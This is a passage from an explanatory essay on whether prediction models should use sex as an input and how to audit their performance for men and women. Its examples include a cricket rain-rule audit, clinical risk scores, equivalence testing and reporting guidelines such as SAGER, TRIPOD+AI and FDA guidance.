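The check itself needs a lot of data. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, consider an analyst who wants to tell apart two possibilities: that a personal attribute fails to help at least one group, or that it helps every group by at least some amount ε. They calculate the lowest error rate that any test could guarantee, where 50% is as bad as tossing a coin. With 100 people, one yes/no attribute such as sex and an ε of one percentage point, the error rate is above 40% for yes/no predictions. To bring the limit down to 25%, the number of people in each group must be at least

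ln(1 + 8 × 0.25) / ln(1 + ε²),

or about 11,000 men and 11,000 women. For a gain of five points, it would be 440 of each.

That is a worst case, in which the two models disagree about everybody. If they disagreed about only one person in ten, the same calculation would give a sample size of about 1,100 people of each sex for a one-point gain. Even so, a hospital with a few hundred patients can't show that adding sex slightly helps both men and women, or rule out that it slightly harms one group.

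### One cricket formula for men and women

In limited-overs cricket, each side bats once, for a fixed number of overs of six balls. When rain shortens a match, the Duckworth-Lewis-Stern method (DLS) resets the target for the side batting second. It uses a table to convert the overs a side has left and the wickets it has not yet lost into a percentage of its resources. Men's and women's internationals use the same table.

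Roy (2026), in *A Fairness Audit of the Duckworth-Lewis-Stern Method*, tested the DLS table on ball-by-ball records of 8,150 internationals played between 2002 and March 2026, 2,442 of them women's. Too few matches are interrupted to compare the sexes, so Roy picked 30 random points in each first innings, predicted the remaining runs with a reconstruction of DLS, and compared each prediction with what the side went on to score.

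In one-day matches (50 overs a side) up to the end of 2022, the formula overpredicted by an average of 1.51 runs for men and 7.63 for women. The gap was 6.13 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.70 to 10.07. Roy computed the interval by resampling whole matches, because the 30 points from one innings share the same teams, pitch and run of play and so are not independent.

The gap remained when Roy compared men and women with similar overs left and the same number of wickets lost, so differences in match situation didn't explain it. Women's predictions were higher relative to actual scores than men's in 55 of 59 situations, and the average gap was 8.34 runs. Weak teams didn't explain it either, since the gap was still 6.72 runs in matches between the strongest cricketing nations. It was positive in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025, but ranged from 15.11 runs in 2021 to −0.39 in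 2023.

In Twenty20 matches (20 overs a side), the formula overpredicted by 7.07 runs for men and 7.58 for women. This half-run gap was significant (p = 0.008) in an ordinary test that counted every sampled point as separate evidence. When Roy resampled whole matches, the interval for the gap ran from −1.10 to 2.12 runs, so the gap was no longer significant.

Roy then trained a small neural network to predict the formula's error from the state of the match and the players' career records, and added its correction to the DLS prediction. A shared version learned from all matches without using sex. A second version consisted of two networks, one for men's matches and one for women's. Roy tested both on matches from 2024 onwards:

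| Average error in runs | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLS alone | +6.19 | +8.55 | −2.36 |
| Shared correction | +1.09 | −3.53 | +4.62 |
| Separate corrections | +0.65 | −3.47 | +4.12 |

For women, the shared correction removed 5.1 runs of overprediction, and the separate one removed only another 0.4. Switching from the shared correction to the separate one reduced the typical error (root mean square) from 22.9 to 22.1 runs for women and increased it from 24.3 to 24.5 for men. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting the formula at all. The shared network may also have had some information about sex from the players' career records, since scoring rates differ between men's and women's cricket.

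The paper's summary presents the women's figures as results for one-day matches, but they cover both formats. In this later mix of matches, DLS alone overpredicted more for men than for women. Roy is right that the corrections improved predictions for women, whose average error fell close to zero. But the corrections overshot for men, so the gap between the sexes in the table widened.

The original 6.13-run gap has weaknesses too. The current official table is proprietary, so Roy rebuilt the method from published figures, and a second reconstruction put the gap at 7.80 runs. The version Roy corrected bases 70% of its projected scoring rate on the innings so far and 30% on a norm for the format. If women score more slowly than that norm, the norm will raise their predictions regardless of the resource table. Varying the 70% weight between 50% and 80% changed the one-day gap by up to 2.19 runs.

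Roy infers that women's sides chase targets several runs too high, but the audit tested forecasts of first-innings runs, not targets. If rain ends a chase early, overvaluing the lost overs could lower the score the chasing side needed. In 417 matches that DLS actually decided, the reconstruction underpredicted one-day scores by 11.1 runs on average, and too few of those were women's matches to measure a gap. Roy also had no data on weather, venue or the toss, and describes the gap as an association, not as an effect of sex.

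If the gap is real, the sensible remedy depends on whether it is constant. A constant gap of 6 runs would need only a sex term. Roy's map of errors suggests that the gap varies with the match situation. With 20 to 25 overs left and six wickets down, the formula underpredicted by 32.4 runs for men and 6.3 for women. A varying gap would need an interaction between sex and match situation, or a separate table for women, but Roy thinks there are not yet enough recent women's matches to build a table from scratch.

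### Separate models for aneurysms

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill. They are more common in men, but women's burst three to four times as often and at smaller sizes. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Kerr, Sen and colleagues, 2025) used scans and health records from 159 women and 378 men to predict which aneurysms would stay stable and which would burst or need repair. The study trained a general model on everyone and a separate model for each sex, and repeated this with five random splits of the patients.

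Their headline comparison uses the best of the five splits. For women, the highest AUROC was 0.946 with the women's model and 0.838 with the general one. For men, it was 0.890 with the men's model and 0.775 with the general one. Averaged over all five splits, the gap for women was smaller, at 0.87 against 0.80, while the gap for men stayed at about 0.10. Women's average accuracy was higher with the general model, at 86% against 82%.

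Only 36 of the women had an unstable aneurysm, so each test included about seven of them and a single patient could change the result a lot. In another comparison in the same study, the general model's average AUROC for women was 0.67 instead of 0.80. These results justify a larger study but not yet a separate model for women.

The outcome is also a problem because 31 of the 36 unstable cases were repairs, which depend on a surgeon's decision. American guidelines recommend surgery at 5.0 cm for women and 5.5 cm for men, so a women's model may have learned partly when surgeons operate on women, and not only how dangerous women's aneurysms are. A general model without sex as an input can't learn a different surgical threshold for each sex.

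As a simpler remedy, Kerr and colleagues also trained a shared model on equal numbers of men and women with aneurysms of similar diameter. AUROC for women was higher than with the general model in all five splits.

### Sex as a stand-in for something measurable

The guideline's two diameters may partly make up for women's smaller bodies. Some researchers instead divide the diameter by the patient's body surface area, and this index has predicted women's outcomes better in some studies but not all. In general, if sex matters only because it correlates with body size or muscle, a model that includes direct measurements of size or muscle doesn't need sex as an input.

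Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, which muscle produces. Because women have less muscle, a woman with the same creatinine as a man is usually clearing it more slowly. The 2021 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, an American research group, therefore includes sex. For a 50-year-old with a creatinine of 88 micromoles per litre, it estimates a filtration rate of 92 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size) for a man and 69 for a woman. Because sex is only a rough proxy for muscle, the equation tends to underestimate the kidney function of a muscular woman and overestimate that of a frail man.

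Cystatin C is a protein that nearly all cells release at a steady rate, so it depends much less on muscle than creatinine does. In 2023 the European Kidney Function Consortium published a cystatin C equation that uses age but neither sex nor race, and it was more accurate than the equations in common use. The American group's own cystatin C equation keeps a sex term, which lowers a woman's estimate by about 7%, compared with 25% in the creatinine example. Using cystatin C instead of creatinine removes most of the need for a sex term, and the two groups disagree about whether the remaining adjustment is worth including.

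The MELD score, which ranks patients on liver transplant waiting lists by their risk of dying within about three months, has kept creatinine and added a sex term. Patients with higher scores get livers sooner. For years the score ignored sex. Because a woman's kidneys are usually in worse condition than a man's at the same creatinine, it understated women's risk and they waited longer. MELD 3.0, which the United States adopted in 2023, adds 1.33 points for women, about as much as a man would gain from a creatinine level 13% higher. The kidney equation implies a larger adjustment, about 27%, but patients with liver failure often lose muscle whatever their sex, so the two adjustments needn't be equal.

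The 1.33 points are an intercept shift, so every woman gets them however much muscle she has. Small patients, who are more often women, are also at a disadvantage because they can't use large livers, and the points can't help with that.

For heart disease, developers have gone further and fitted separate models for men and women. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, estimate a person's risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure using different weights for each sex, and leave race out. Their developers had data on more than six million people, so variance, a common problem in small studies, was hardly a concern. The equations also use kidney function, which doctors usually estimate from creatinine and sex, so sex affects the result through both the weights and this input.

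Fitting the sexes separately doesn't guarantee calibration. The older Pooled Cohort Equations had separate versions for men and women, yet *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which they misestimated risk by sex. A model can fit the men and women in its training data and still be wrong for a later generation with different habits and treatments. Pfohl and colleagues also trained their own heart-risk models, some on everyone and some on each group separately, and compared ordinary training with methods that force error rates or accuracy to be more equal. The fairness methods typically brought no group more benefit than ordinary training with a treatment threshold based on the drug's benefits and harms.

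## What a subgroup analysis can and cannot show

Whichever model an organisation chooses, it can run a subgroup analysis, which measures how well the model performs for men and for women separately. Many such analyses include too few people to show whether performance differs by sex, and even a well-measured difference may have a cause other than unfairness.

### What to measure for each sex

Suppose the depot uses its sex-blind model in the five-point version of the lifting test, with a pass mark of 57. With unlimited data, it would get these results:

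| Measure | Question it answers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Do capable people score higher than the rest? | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Average estimate | How many does the model expect to cope? | 58% | 30% |
| Base rate | How many do cope? | 64% | 24% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Are the estimates too low or too high? | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity | How many capable people pass? | 80% | 60% |
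| False positive rate | How many of the rest pass? | 30% | 13% |
| Positive predictive value | How many of those who pass can cope? | 82% | 60% |

The model ranks women as well as it ranks men, but it predicts that 30 women in 100 will cope when only 24 do. AUROC can't reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the estimates would then operate too cautiously on everyone. In a study of 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted.

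The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of people who had the outcome by the number the model predicted. The calibration intercept describes the same error on the log-odds scale, as the constant an analyst would add to every estimate to get the average right. Here it would be negative for women and positive for men. The calibration slope describes the spread of the estimates. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, too high for people with a good chance of the outcome and too low for people with a poor one. If the bar were too thick for small hands, so that women's lifts measured their strength less accurately, a model fitted mostly to men would have a slope below 1 for women.

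A model can pass these checks and still give inaccurate estimates in part of its range. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which compares the estimates with observed outcomes. An analyst can draw one for each sex.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate depend on the pass mark, so the depot should calculate them at the mark it uses. When the outcome is on a scale, such as a grade, the analyst should also report the signed error, which is the prediction minus the result. A model that scores women 2 points too high on average and men 2 points too low may have the same typical size of error for both, and only the signed error shows which sex it favours.

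### How many people it takes

The sample available for a subgroup analysis is often smaller than the number of patients in the subgroup. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the outcome, so a hospital with 5,000 female patients and 50 cases among them has a sample of 50 for estimating sensitivity in women.

Suppose a test's true sensitivity is 80% for men and 70% for women. The number of cases needed in each sex to detect the gap is roughly

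n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Here n is about 290. If 5% of women have the disease, the study needs about 5,800 women. To detect a gap of 5 points, between 80% and 75%, it would need about 1,090 cases in each sex.

Many studies have few cases in each subgroup. With 40 cases, a sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The difference between two groups of that size is uncertain by about 18 points, and a study would usually detect a gap only if it were at least 25 points. The research behind the US Army's fitness test included only 46 women.

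The usual formula for these intervals fails when a test catches every case, because it gives an interval of zero width. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing subgroups, uses the Wilson interval instead. For a test that caught 40 out of 40 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) ran a test on simulated data with a planted gap of 0.15. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a gap as unresolved when the sample can't confirm it. Someone who suspects harm in a group too small to test can still examine which inputs the model uses, how it makes decisions and what the organisation has done in practice.

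Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic records for 16 diseases, with patients divided in 15 ways, such as by sex, income or housing. Larger gaps were only moderately more likely to reach significance (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they measured each gap against the smallest gap the sample could reliably detect. If an audit lists only the significant gaps, the list therefore partly reflects which groups were large.

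### When the difference is not significant

Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no unfairness because the model treats the groups alike, because the audit tested the wrong features, or because a group was too small. The result looks the same in each case. Two clinical papers from 2026 still treat a non-significant difference as evidence that a model is fair.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 3-month prognosis of cerebral venous thrombosis*, built a model to predict who recovers poorly from a blood clot in the veins of the brain. They found no significant difference between the sexes in how the model's estimates related to patients' outcomes (p = 0.42), and called its performance "consistent and unbiased". But sex itself was significant in the same regression (p = 0.042), which suggests that men and women with the same estimate had slightly different outcomes.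 Cleary's method tests for this kind of gap in intercepts.

The paper also compared the sexes among 152 patients at another hospital, where sensitivity was 75% for men and 73% for women. Only 61 of the patients were women, and only 46 of the 152 had a poor outcome. If men and women had poor outcomes at similar rates, about 18 of those 46 were women, so the women's sensitivity is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The paper gives an interval of 65% to 81% for women, but an interval that narrow would require nearly 120 women with poor outcomes.

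In *Metabolic dynamic score and machine learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to predict which patients with rectal cancer would have no tumour left after chemotherapy and radiation. At a second hospital, the model's AUROC was 0.92 for men and 0.91 for women (p = 0.76), and they concluded that it had no significant gender bias. A very large gap in ranking looks unlikely. But only 99 of the 454 patients had the outcome, perhaps 46 of them women, so by a standard approximation the difference is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The comparison also doesn't test calibration, because AUROC measures only ranking.

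Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *FatigueFormer*. Their model uses electrical signals from the upper arm to classify people as relaxed, exerted or fatigued. They recorded 15 men and 15 women holding contractions at four strengths, and tested the model on people it had not trained on. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false classifications. At 80% of maximum strength, the score was 67 for men and 53 for women. At 60%, it was 53 for men and 62 for women. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, but Zhang and colleagues wrote that the comparisons "do not establish equivalent performance between sexes".

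To show that a gap is small, an analyst needs a different test. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap and asks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin and asks the data to rule that out. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply it to insurance prices. They fix the margin in advance, calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap, and give one of three verdicts:

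- pass, if the whole interval lies within the margin
- fail, if the whole interval lies outside it
- insufficient information, if the interval crosses the margin

Suppose the depot allows a gap in sensitivity of up to 10 points. With 40 capable people of each sex, even identical measured sensitivities of 80% would give an interval for the difference of −15 to +15 points, so the verdict would be "insufficient information". If the true sensitivities were equal, the depot would need about 275 capable people of each sex for an 80% chance of passing.

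Equivalence testing also helps when samples are very large. With 30,000 cases of each sex, a one-point gap would usually be statistically significant, although it may not matter in practice.

The result depends heavily on the margin, and an analyst who chooses it after seeing the data can choose one that gives the result they want. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on practical importance instead of a round number. The depot could set it by deciding how many more capable women than capable men, per hundred of each, it would be willing to turn away by mistake.

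### Gaps produced by chance

Analysts can also find differences that don't exist. If a model treats everyone alike and an analyst runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all other patients and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This limits false alarms, but with 20 comparisons, the study that needed 290 cases in each sex would need about 550.

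Zhang and colleagues used a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Working backwards from their corrected figures gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.018 and 0.046 for the gaps at 80% and 20% of maximum strength, so both gaps would have counted as significant without the correction. An analyst whose main question is whether the model works equally well for men and women should state that in advance and test the difference between the sexes separately from any search through other subgroups.

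Repeated measurements of the same person can make a sample look much bigger than it is. Zhang and colleagues had 48,677 half-second windows of muscle signal, but from only 30 people, and neighbouring windows overlapped. If the depot records 25 lifts from each of 40 women, it has 1,000 lifts. When any two lifts by the same woman have a correlation of 0.5, these are worth only

1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.5) ≈ 77

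independent lifts for estimating an average.

The remedy is to resample people. The analyst draws 40 women at random from the 40, allowing repeats, keeps all the lifts of each woman drawn, and recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Zhang and colleagues resampled participants this way. The gap in Twenty20 cricket was no longer significant when the analyst resampled whole matches.

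Another common mistake is to report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups as if it would be zero for a fair model. The gap can't be negative, so random variation makes it greater than zero on average. If a test catches 80% of cases in both sexes, and each sex has 40 cases, the measured gap will average about 7 points. With ten such groups, it will average about 19 points.

Roy and colleagues test whether a gap could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among people with the same outcome and recalculating the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

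When subgroups are small, such as women over 60 at one hospital, partial pooling can give better estimates by moving each group's result towards the average, with small groups moved furthest. Suppose a test catches 80% of cases among women overall but only 60% among women over 60, and true sensitivity varies between age groups with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The pooled estimate for the older group would be 75% if it had 20 cases and 65% if it had 200. But pooling can hide a serious failure in a small group, so an analyst should report the raw figure as well.

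### What a real gap proves

Even with plenty of data and a proper analysis, the depot may still find a performance gap between men and women. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that neither such a gap nor equal performance is enough to show whether a model is fair.

If men and women differ in their inputs or base rates, measures such as sensitivity usually differ between them too, as they did in the original lifting test. This is true even in the ideal case, where the data represent the population and the model gives everyone the correct probability for their inputs.

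Which measures stay equal depends on how the groups differ. The table shows what a correct model guarantees in four simple cases:

| How the sexes differ | Sex-blind model | Sex-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, same chance of the outcome at each input | Calibration | Calibration |
| Same inputs, different chance of the outcome | Neither | Calibration |
| Disease more common in one sex, same symptoms | Equal error rates | Calibration |
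| Disease equally common, different symptoms | Neither | Calibration |

The original lifting test belongs in the first row. In the third row, sick men and sick women have the same symptoms, so a model that ignores sex detects the disease equally often in both. But the same symptoms mean a lower chance of disease in the sex where it is rarer. Adding sex to the model corrects its probability estimates but makes the error rates unequal, so an auditor who looked only at error rates would think the better model was less fair.

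Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a difference in populations explains a gap. The analyst counts some people more heavily than others, so that one group has the same mix of inputs as the other, and compares the groups again. In the original lifting test, the whole gap came from the difference in strength. If the depot reweighted the men's results to match the women's distribution of lifts, the men's sensitivity would fall from 86% to the women's 61%, and the other rates would match as well.

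In the five-point version, weighting wouldn't close the gap, because equal lifts don't give men and women equal chances. The positive predictive value would fall from 82% to 76% for men but would still be only 60% for women.

Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in inputs explained much of the gap when the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted whether they had public health insurance. For insurance, including race and ethnicity as an input improved the predictions for nearly every group.

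The method can pass a bad model. In the original lifting test, a sex-blind model that ignored the lift and guessed at random would pass the check, because it would perform equally badly for men and women with the same lift. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that weighting alone can't separate errors caused by a poor fit from those that even the best model would make. The depot should also check whether a better model is possible.

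Equal performance can hide a problem too. The five-point model had almost the same AUROC for men and women but overestimated women's chances. Errors in the records can also be hidden. If the careless foreman wrongly failed one in five capable women regardless of their lift, the women's measured sensitivity wouldn't change, because the capable women he recorded correctly would be a random sample of all capable women.

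Who is in the data also limits what a subgroup analysis can show. A depot that hires only people who lift 55 or more never learns how the others would have done, so it can't measure sensitivity. It can still check calibration among the people it hired, because it selected them by lift alone. But if struggling women tended to leave before anyone recorded their results, that check would mislead too, since selection would depend on both sex and outcome.

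Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to cases where predicting as accurately as possible for each group serves the aims of fairness. That condition is reasonable to assume when every patient who would benefit from a drug can have it. It is more doubtful for a depot with 1,000 jobs and 2,000 applicants, where hiring one person means rejecting another and accurate predictions don't settle how to divide the jobs.

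## What separate reporting for men and women adds

Once the depot has measured how well its test works for each sex, it can publish the two sets of results side by side. Publishing them doesn't change the scores, as fitting separate models would, or who passes, as setting separate pass marks would. In the original lifting test, 142 of every 1,000 women who apply can do the job but fail the test, and publishing that number won't change it. But women who are thinking of applying will know about it, as will other depots that are thinking of buying the test.

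### What a pooled figure can hide

The earlier score that ignored the lift gave every man 64% and every woman 36%, so it separates people only by sex. Its AUROC is 0.64 for everyone together but 0.50 among men and among women, because everyone of the same sex ties.

To see why, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The capable group contains 638 men and 362 women, and the incapable group contains 362 men and 638 women. AUROC counts a tie as half, and there are four ways to pair a capable person with an incapable one:

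| Capable person | Incapable person | Share of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 40.7% | Capable person |
| Man | Man | 23.1% | Tie |
| Woman | Woman | 23.1% | Tie |
| Woman | Man | 13.1% | Incapable person |

The total is 0.407 + ½ × (0.231 + 0.231) = 0.64. More generally, if men make up a share a of the capable people and a share b of the rest, the AUROC of a score that says only "man" or "woman", with men higher, is

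½ + ½(a − b).

So the pooled AUROC also depends on the ratio of men to women among applicants. With nine male applicants for every woman, a is 94%, b is 84%, and the AUROC of the same score falls to 0.55.

Pooling men and women raises the lifting test's AUROC slightly in this way, from 0.84 within each sex to 0.85 for everyone. Many of the pooled pairs match a capable man with an incapable woman, and those are the easiest to put in the right order. The pooled figure correctly measures how well the test ranks applicants if the depot hires from a single list, but it doesn't measure how well the test ranks women against other women.

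The opposite can also happen, which I think is more worrying. Suppose the bar is so thick that women's lifts depend entirely on luck. Women still average 50 and 36% of them can do the job, but their scores don't help identify which ones. With nine male applicants for every woman, the pooled AUROC is 0.82, barely below the men's 0.84. Only 1% of the pairs used to calculate it compare a woman with another woman. At a pass mark of 55, the test passes 83% of all capable applicants but only 31% of the capable women.

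### What researchers and manufacturers should report

The broadest recommendations are the SAGER guidelines, which a panel of 13 experts wrote for the European Association of Science Editors. Heidari, Babor and colleagues (2016), in *Sex and Gender Equity in Research*, ask researchers to present data separately by sex wherever appropriate, and to report any analysis by sex whether or not it finds a difference. They also ask researchers to say how they determined people's sex, for example by asking them or by genetic testing.

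Drug safety was part of the motivation for separate reporting. Of ten prescription drugs that left the American market between 1997 and 2001, eight did more harm to women than to men. American regulators later recommended half the usual dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, because women were more susceptible to its risks. Heidari and colleagues argue that analysis by sex would have revealed enough to guide doses before approval. That seems optimistic for rare side effects, which a trial can easily miss in both sexes. But the zolpidem case shows how reporting results by sex can lead to different standards for men and women.

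Only about 7% of the editors and scientists the panel surveyed said their journals had any policy on sex or gender. *The importance of integrating gender differences in nursing research* reports that by the end of 2024, the World Health Organization had adopted the guidelines and an international committee of medical journal editors had endorsed them. Five of seven major Korean nursing journals included them in their instructions to authors.

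TRIPOD+AI is the main reporting checklist for prediction models in medicine. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report a model's performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups". They also ask whether researchers assessed the outcome the same way across social groups, which at the depot would mean asking whether the foreman judges men and women alike. The checklist covers only what researchers should disclose, not how to build or test a model, and it doesn't name sex as a subgroup that every study must cover. The shorter checklist for abstracts includes performance with confidence intervals but doesn't mention subgroups, so someone reading only the abstract may see only the pooled figure.

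The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, recommends in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that manufacturers analyse performance by sex, age, race and several other characteristics, and put the results in the device's labelling. If the device can run at several thresholds, the FDA recommends doing this for each one. It warns that results for the whole population may hide poor performance in a subgroup. It also warns that if one group has more disease in the training data, a model may learn to use group membership as a shortcut. The "man or woman" score is an extreme example of this.

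Separate reporting can affect decisions, because the FDA notes in its draft guidance that poor results in a subgroup may narrow the range of patients for whom a device is suitable. Even the final version would not be binding, however. In October 2026, the agency listed finalising the guidance among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

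### What they do report

Few manufacturers have published results by sex. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. The public records included some assessment of bias for 60 devices, including 49 (about 7% of the total) for which the assessment covered sex. Only 31 records described the demographics of the study participants.

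These numbers measure what a doctor or patient can look up, which may be less than the regulator saw. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, another analysis of public FDA records, notes that manufacturers may have submitted information that never became public.

Academic papers do somewhat better, depending on what one counts. Rountree and Lin (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on heart disease and 22 on COVID-19. None used what the reviewers call a fairness metric, such as equal error rates or equal pass rates. The reviewers had expected more from the COVID-19 papers, because researchers wrote them after such metrics had become an active research area. Comparing AUROC across sex or race was "somewhat common", though not routine.

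Some of these papers reported results for men and women separately, but often with a measure that can't reveal unequal errors. The lifting test, for instance, has the same AUROC for both sexes but fails capable women far more often than capable men. Six of the heart-disease papers and two of the COVID-19 papers fitted separate models for men and women, but a paper can do that and still report only one overall result. The review covered two diseases and only prominent papers, so practice elsewhere may differ. In a quick search in January 2025, the reviewers found five newer models, for conditions including postpartum depression, whose developers had made fairness metrics central to the evaluation.

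With fitness tests, readers often can't even tell what standard people had to meet. Martinsson, Pojskic and colleagues (2026), in *Methods Used to Assess Physical Abilities in Police Students*, found 84 studies of tests that police training programmes used to select or assess students. Only 19 reported sex-specific standards. The other 65 didn't necessarily hold men and women to the same standard, since most studies didn't say which kind applied and some included only one sex. The count also doesn't show how many studies published separate results for men and women.

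Even among the 19, "sex-specific" covered several different things:

- Some programmes gave women more time to finish a run.
- Some studies estimated aerobic capacity from the same run with a different equation for each sex, which is closer to having separate models.
- One used different tests altogether, with pull-ups and a 1,000-metre run for men and sit-ups and an 800-metre run for women.
- One let women drag a dummy that men had to carry.

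Without such details, separate results are hard to interpret. The depot could get a 69% pass rate for both men and women by setting the men's mark at 55 and the women's at 45. A reader who saw only the pass rates might conclude that men and women had performed equally well.

### A rank within one's own sex

An organisation can also report separately to individuals, by telling them how they compare with others of their own sex. Sex-normed military fitness scores work on a similar idea. At the depot, the results would look like this:

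| Applicant | Lift | Beats this share of own sex | Chance of coping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 60 | 84% | 69% |
| Man | 60 | 50% | 69% |
| Man | 70 | 84% | 93% |

The woman and the first man have the same chance of coping with the crates despite very different ranks, while she and the second man have the same rank but very different chances. Both numbers are correct, because the rank shows how unusual a lift is for someone of that sex and the chance shows how likely the person is to manage the job.

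A person's rank within their own sex is sometimes more useful than a predicted chance. In the Sudanese blood study, a haemoglobin of 12.5 was about average for a woman but lower than nearly nine in ten men's readings, which would matter to a doctor looking for hidden bleeding. An employer who needs crates moved would instead want to know the chance that the person can do the job.

Applying a single cutoff to the ranks within each sex creates two standards. If the depot passed everyone who reached the median for their own sex, the pass mark would be 60 for men and 50 for women. A man at his pass mark would have a 69% chance of coping, and a woman at hers would have a 31% chance. There may be reasons to use two standards, but that decision goes beyond presenting results separately.

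Powerlifting has a score that shows the difference well. Lifters compete in weight classes on the total of their best squat, bench press and deadlift. To compare lifters of different sizes, federations divide each total by an amount that depends on body weight. Peyen, Nuermaimaiti and Cunningham (2025), in *Discussing Diminishing Returns*, propose a new formula of this kind:

score = y / f(x)

where y is the lifter's total, x is body weight and f(x) is the average total of competitors who weigh x. They fitted f separately for men and women, using an S-shaped curve and a large public database of competition results.

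Their curves put the average total at about 316 kg for a 70 kg woman and 477 kg for a 70 kg man. A woman of that weight who lifts 400 kg therefore scores 1.27, and a man who lifts 500 kg scores 1.05. She is further above the average for women her size than he is for men his size, but he lifts 100 kg more. A federation awarding a prize for the best performance might compare their scores, while someone choosing a person to move a heavy load should compare the weights they lifted.

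The score may not be a fair way to award the prize. Peyen and colleagues noticed that women's scores appeared more skewed than men's, and they concluded that the score may not be suitable for comparing the sexes. They judged this from the shapes of the two distributions, without a formal test, but the concern makes sense. Suppose a score of 1.5 puts a man in the top 2% of men and a woman in the top 4% of women. They would tie, although his result is rarer among men than hers is among women.

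Replacing the score with a percentile for each sex would solve that problem, but the percentile would still describe only people who enter powerlifting competitions. The women's curve is also less reliable than the men's. It bends at a body weight of around 25 kg, and only three women in the database weighed less than that. Peyen and colleagues take this to mean they need more data or a better model.

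### Noisy figures and misread gaps

One objection to separate reporting is that figures for small groups are unreliable. The subgroup analyses showed that this is a serious problem, and it affects many devices. The median sample size in the FDA records that gave one was 300 people. If half of them were women and a third of the women had the disease, the study would have 50 cases among women, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

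Heidari and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the raw data for men and women separately, even when a study is too small to support conclusions about sex, so that others can combine them. They advise against looking for differences afterwards in such a study. Six studies of that size would together have 300 cases among women, which would reduce the uncertainty to about 4.5 points. Combining the data works only if the studies used the same threshold and defined the disease and sex in the same way, so researchers need to publish those details too.

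Publishing every result by sex also helps keep readers from overestimating how differently models treat men and women. If researchers report results by sex only when they find a significant gap, the published gaps will be larger on average than the real ones.

The other objection is that people will treat a published gap as a fixed fact about men and women. Heidari and colleagues also anticipate this one. They caution that a correlation with biology isn't evidence of a physiological cause, and ask researchers to consider social and cultural explanations. The sex gap in the chest X-ray models reversed from one collection of images to the other, so anyone who had seen only one collection could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about women's bodies.

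An accurate figure can mislead if it appears alone. Suppose the depot published only the positive predictive values from the original test, 79% for men and 71% for women. Another employer might wrongly conclude that a woman is less likely to cope than a man with the same score, and start preferring the man. In fact, a man and a woman who both lift 60 have the same chance of coping. The depot could prevent this mistake by also publishing the success rates of men and women at each score. I think this is better than publishing nothing, because an employer without any figures could still make the same wrong assumption and would have no way to check it.

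## A hard case: the US Army's sex-neutral fitness test

The US Army used to grade soldiers against others of their own sex. It then tried a single standard for everyone, returned to grading by sex, and since 2025 has used both, depending on the soldier's job. It faced the depot's problem with real tasks and data on very few women.

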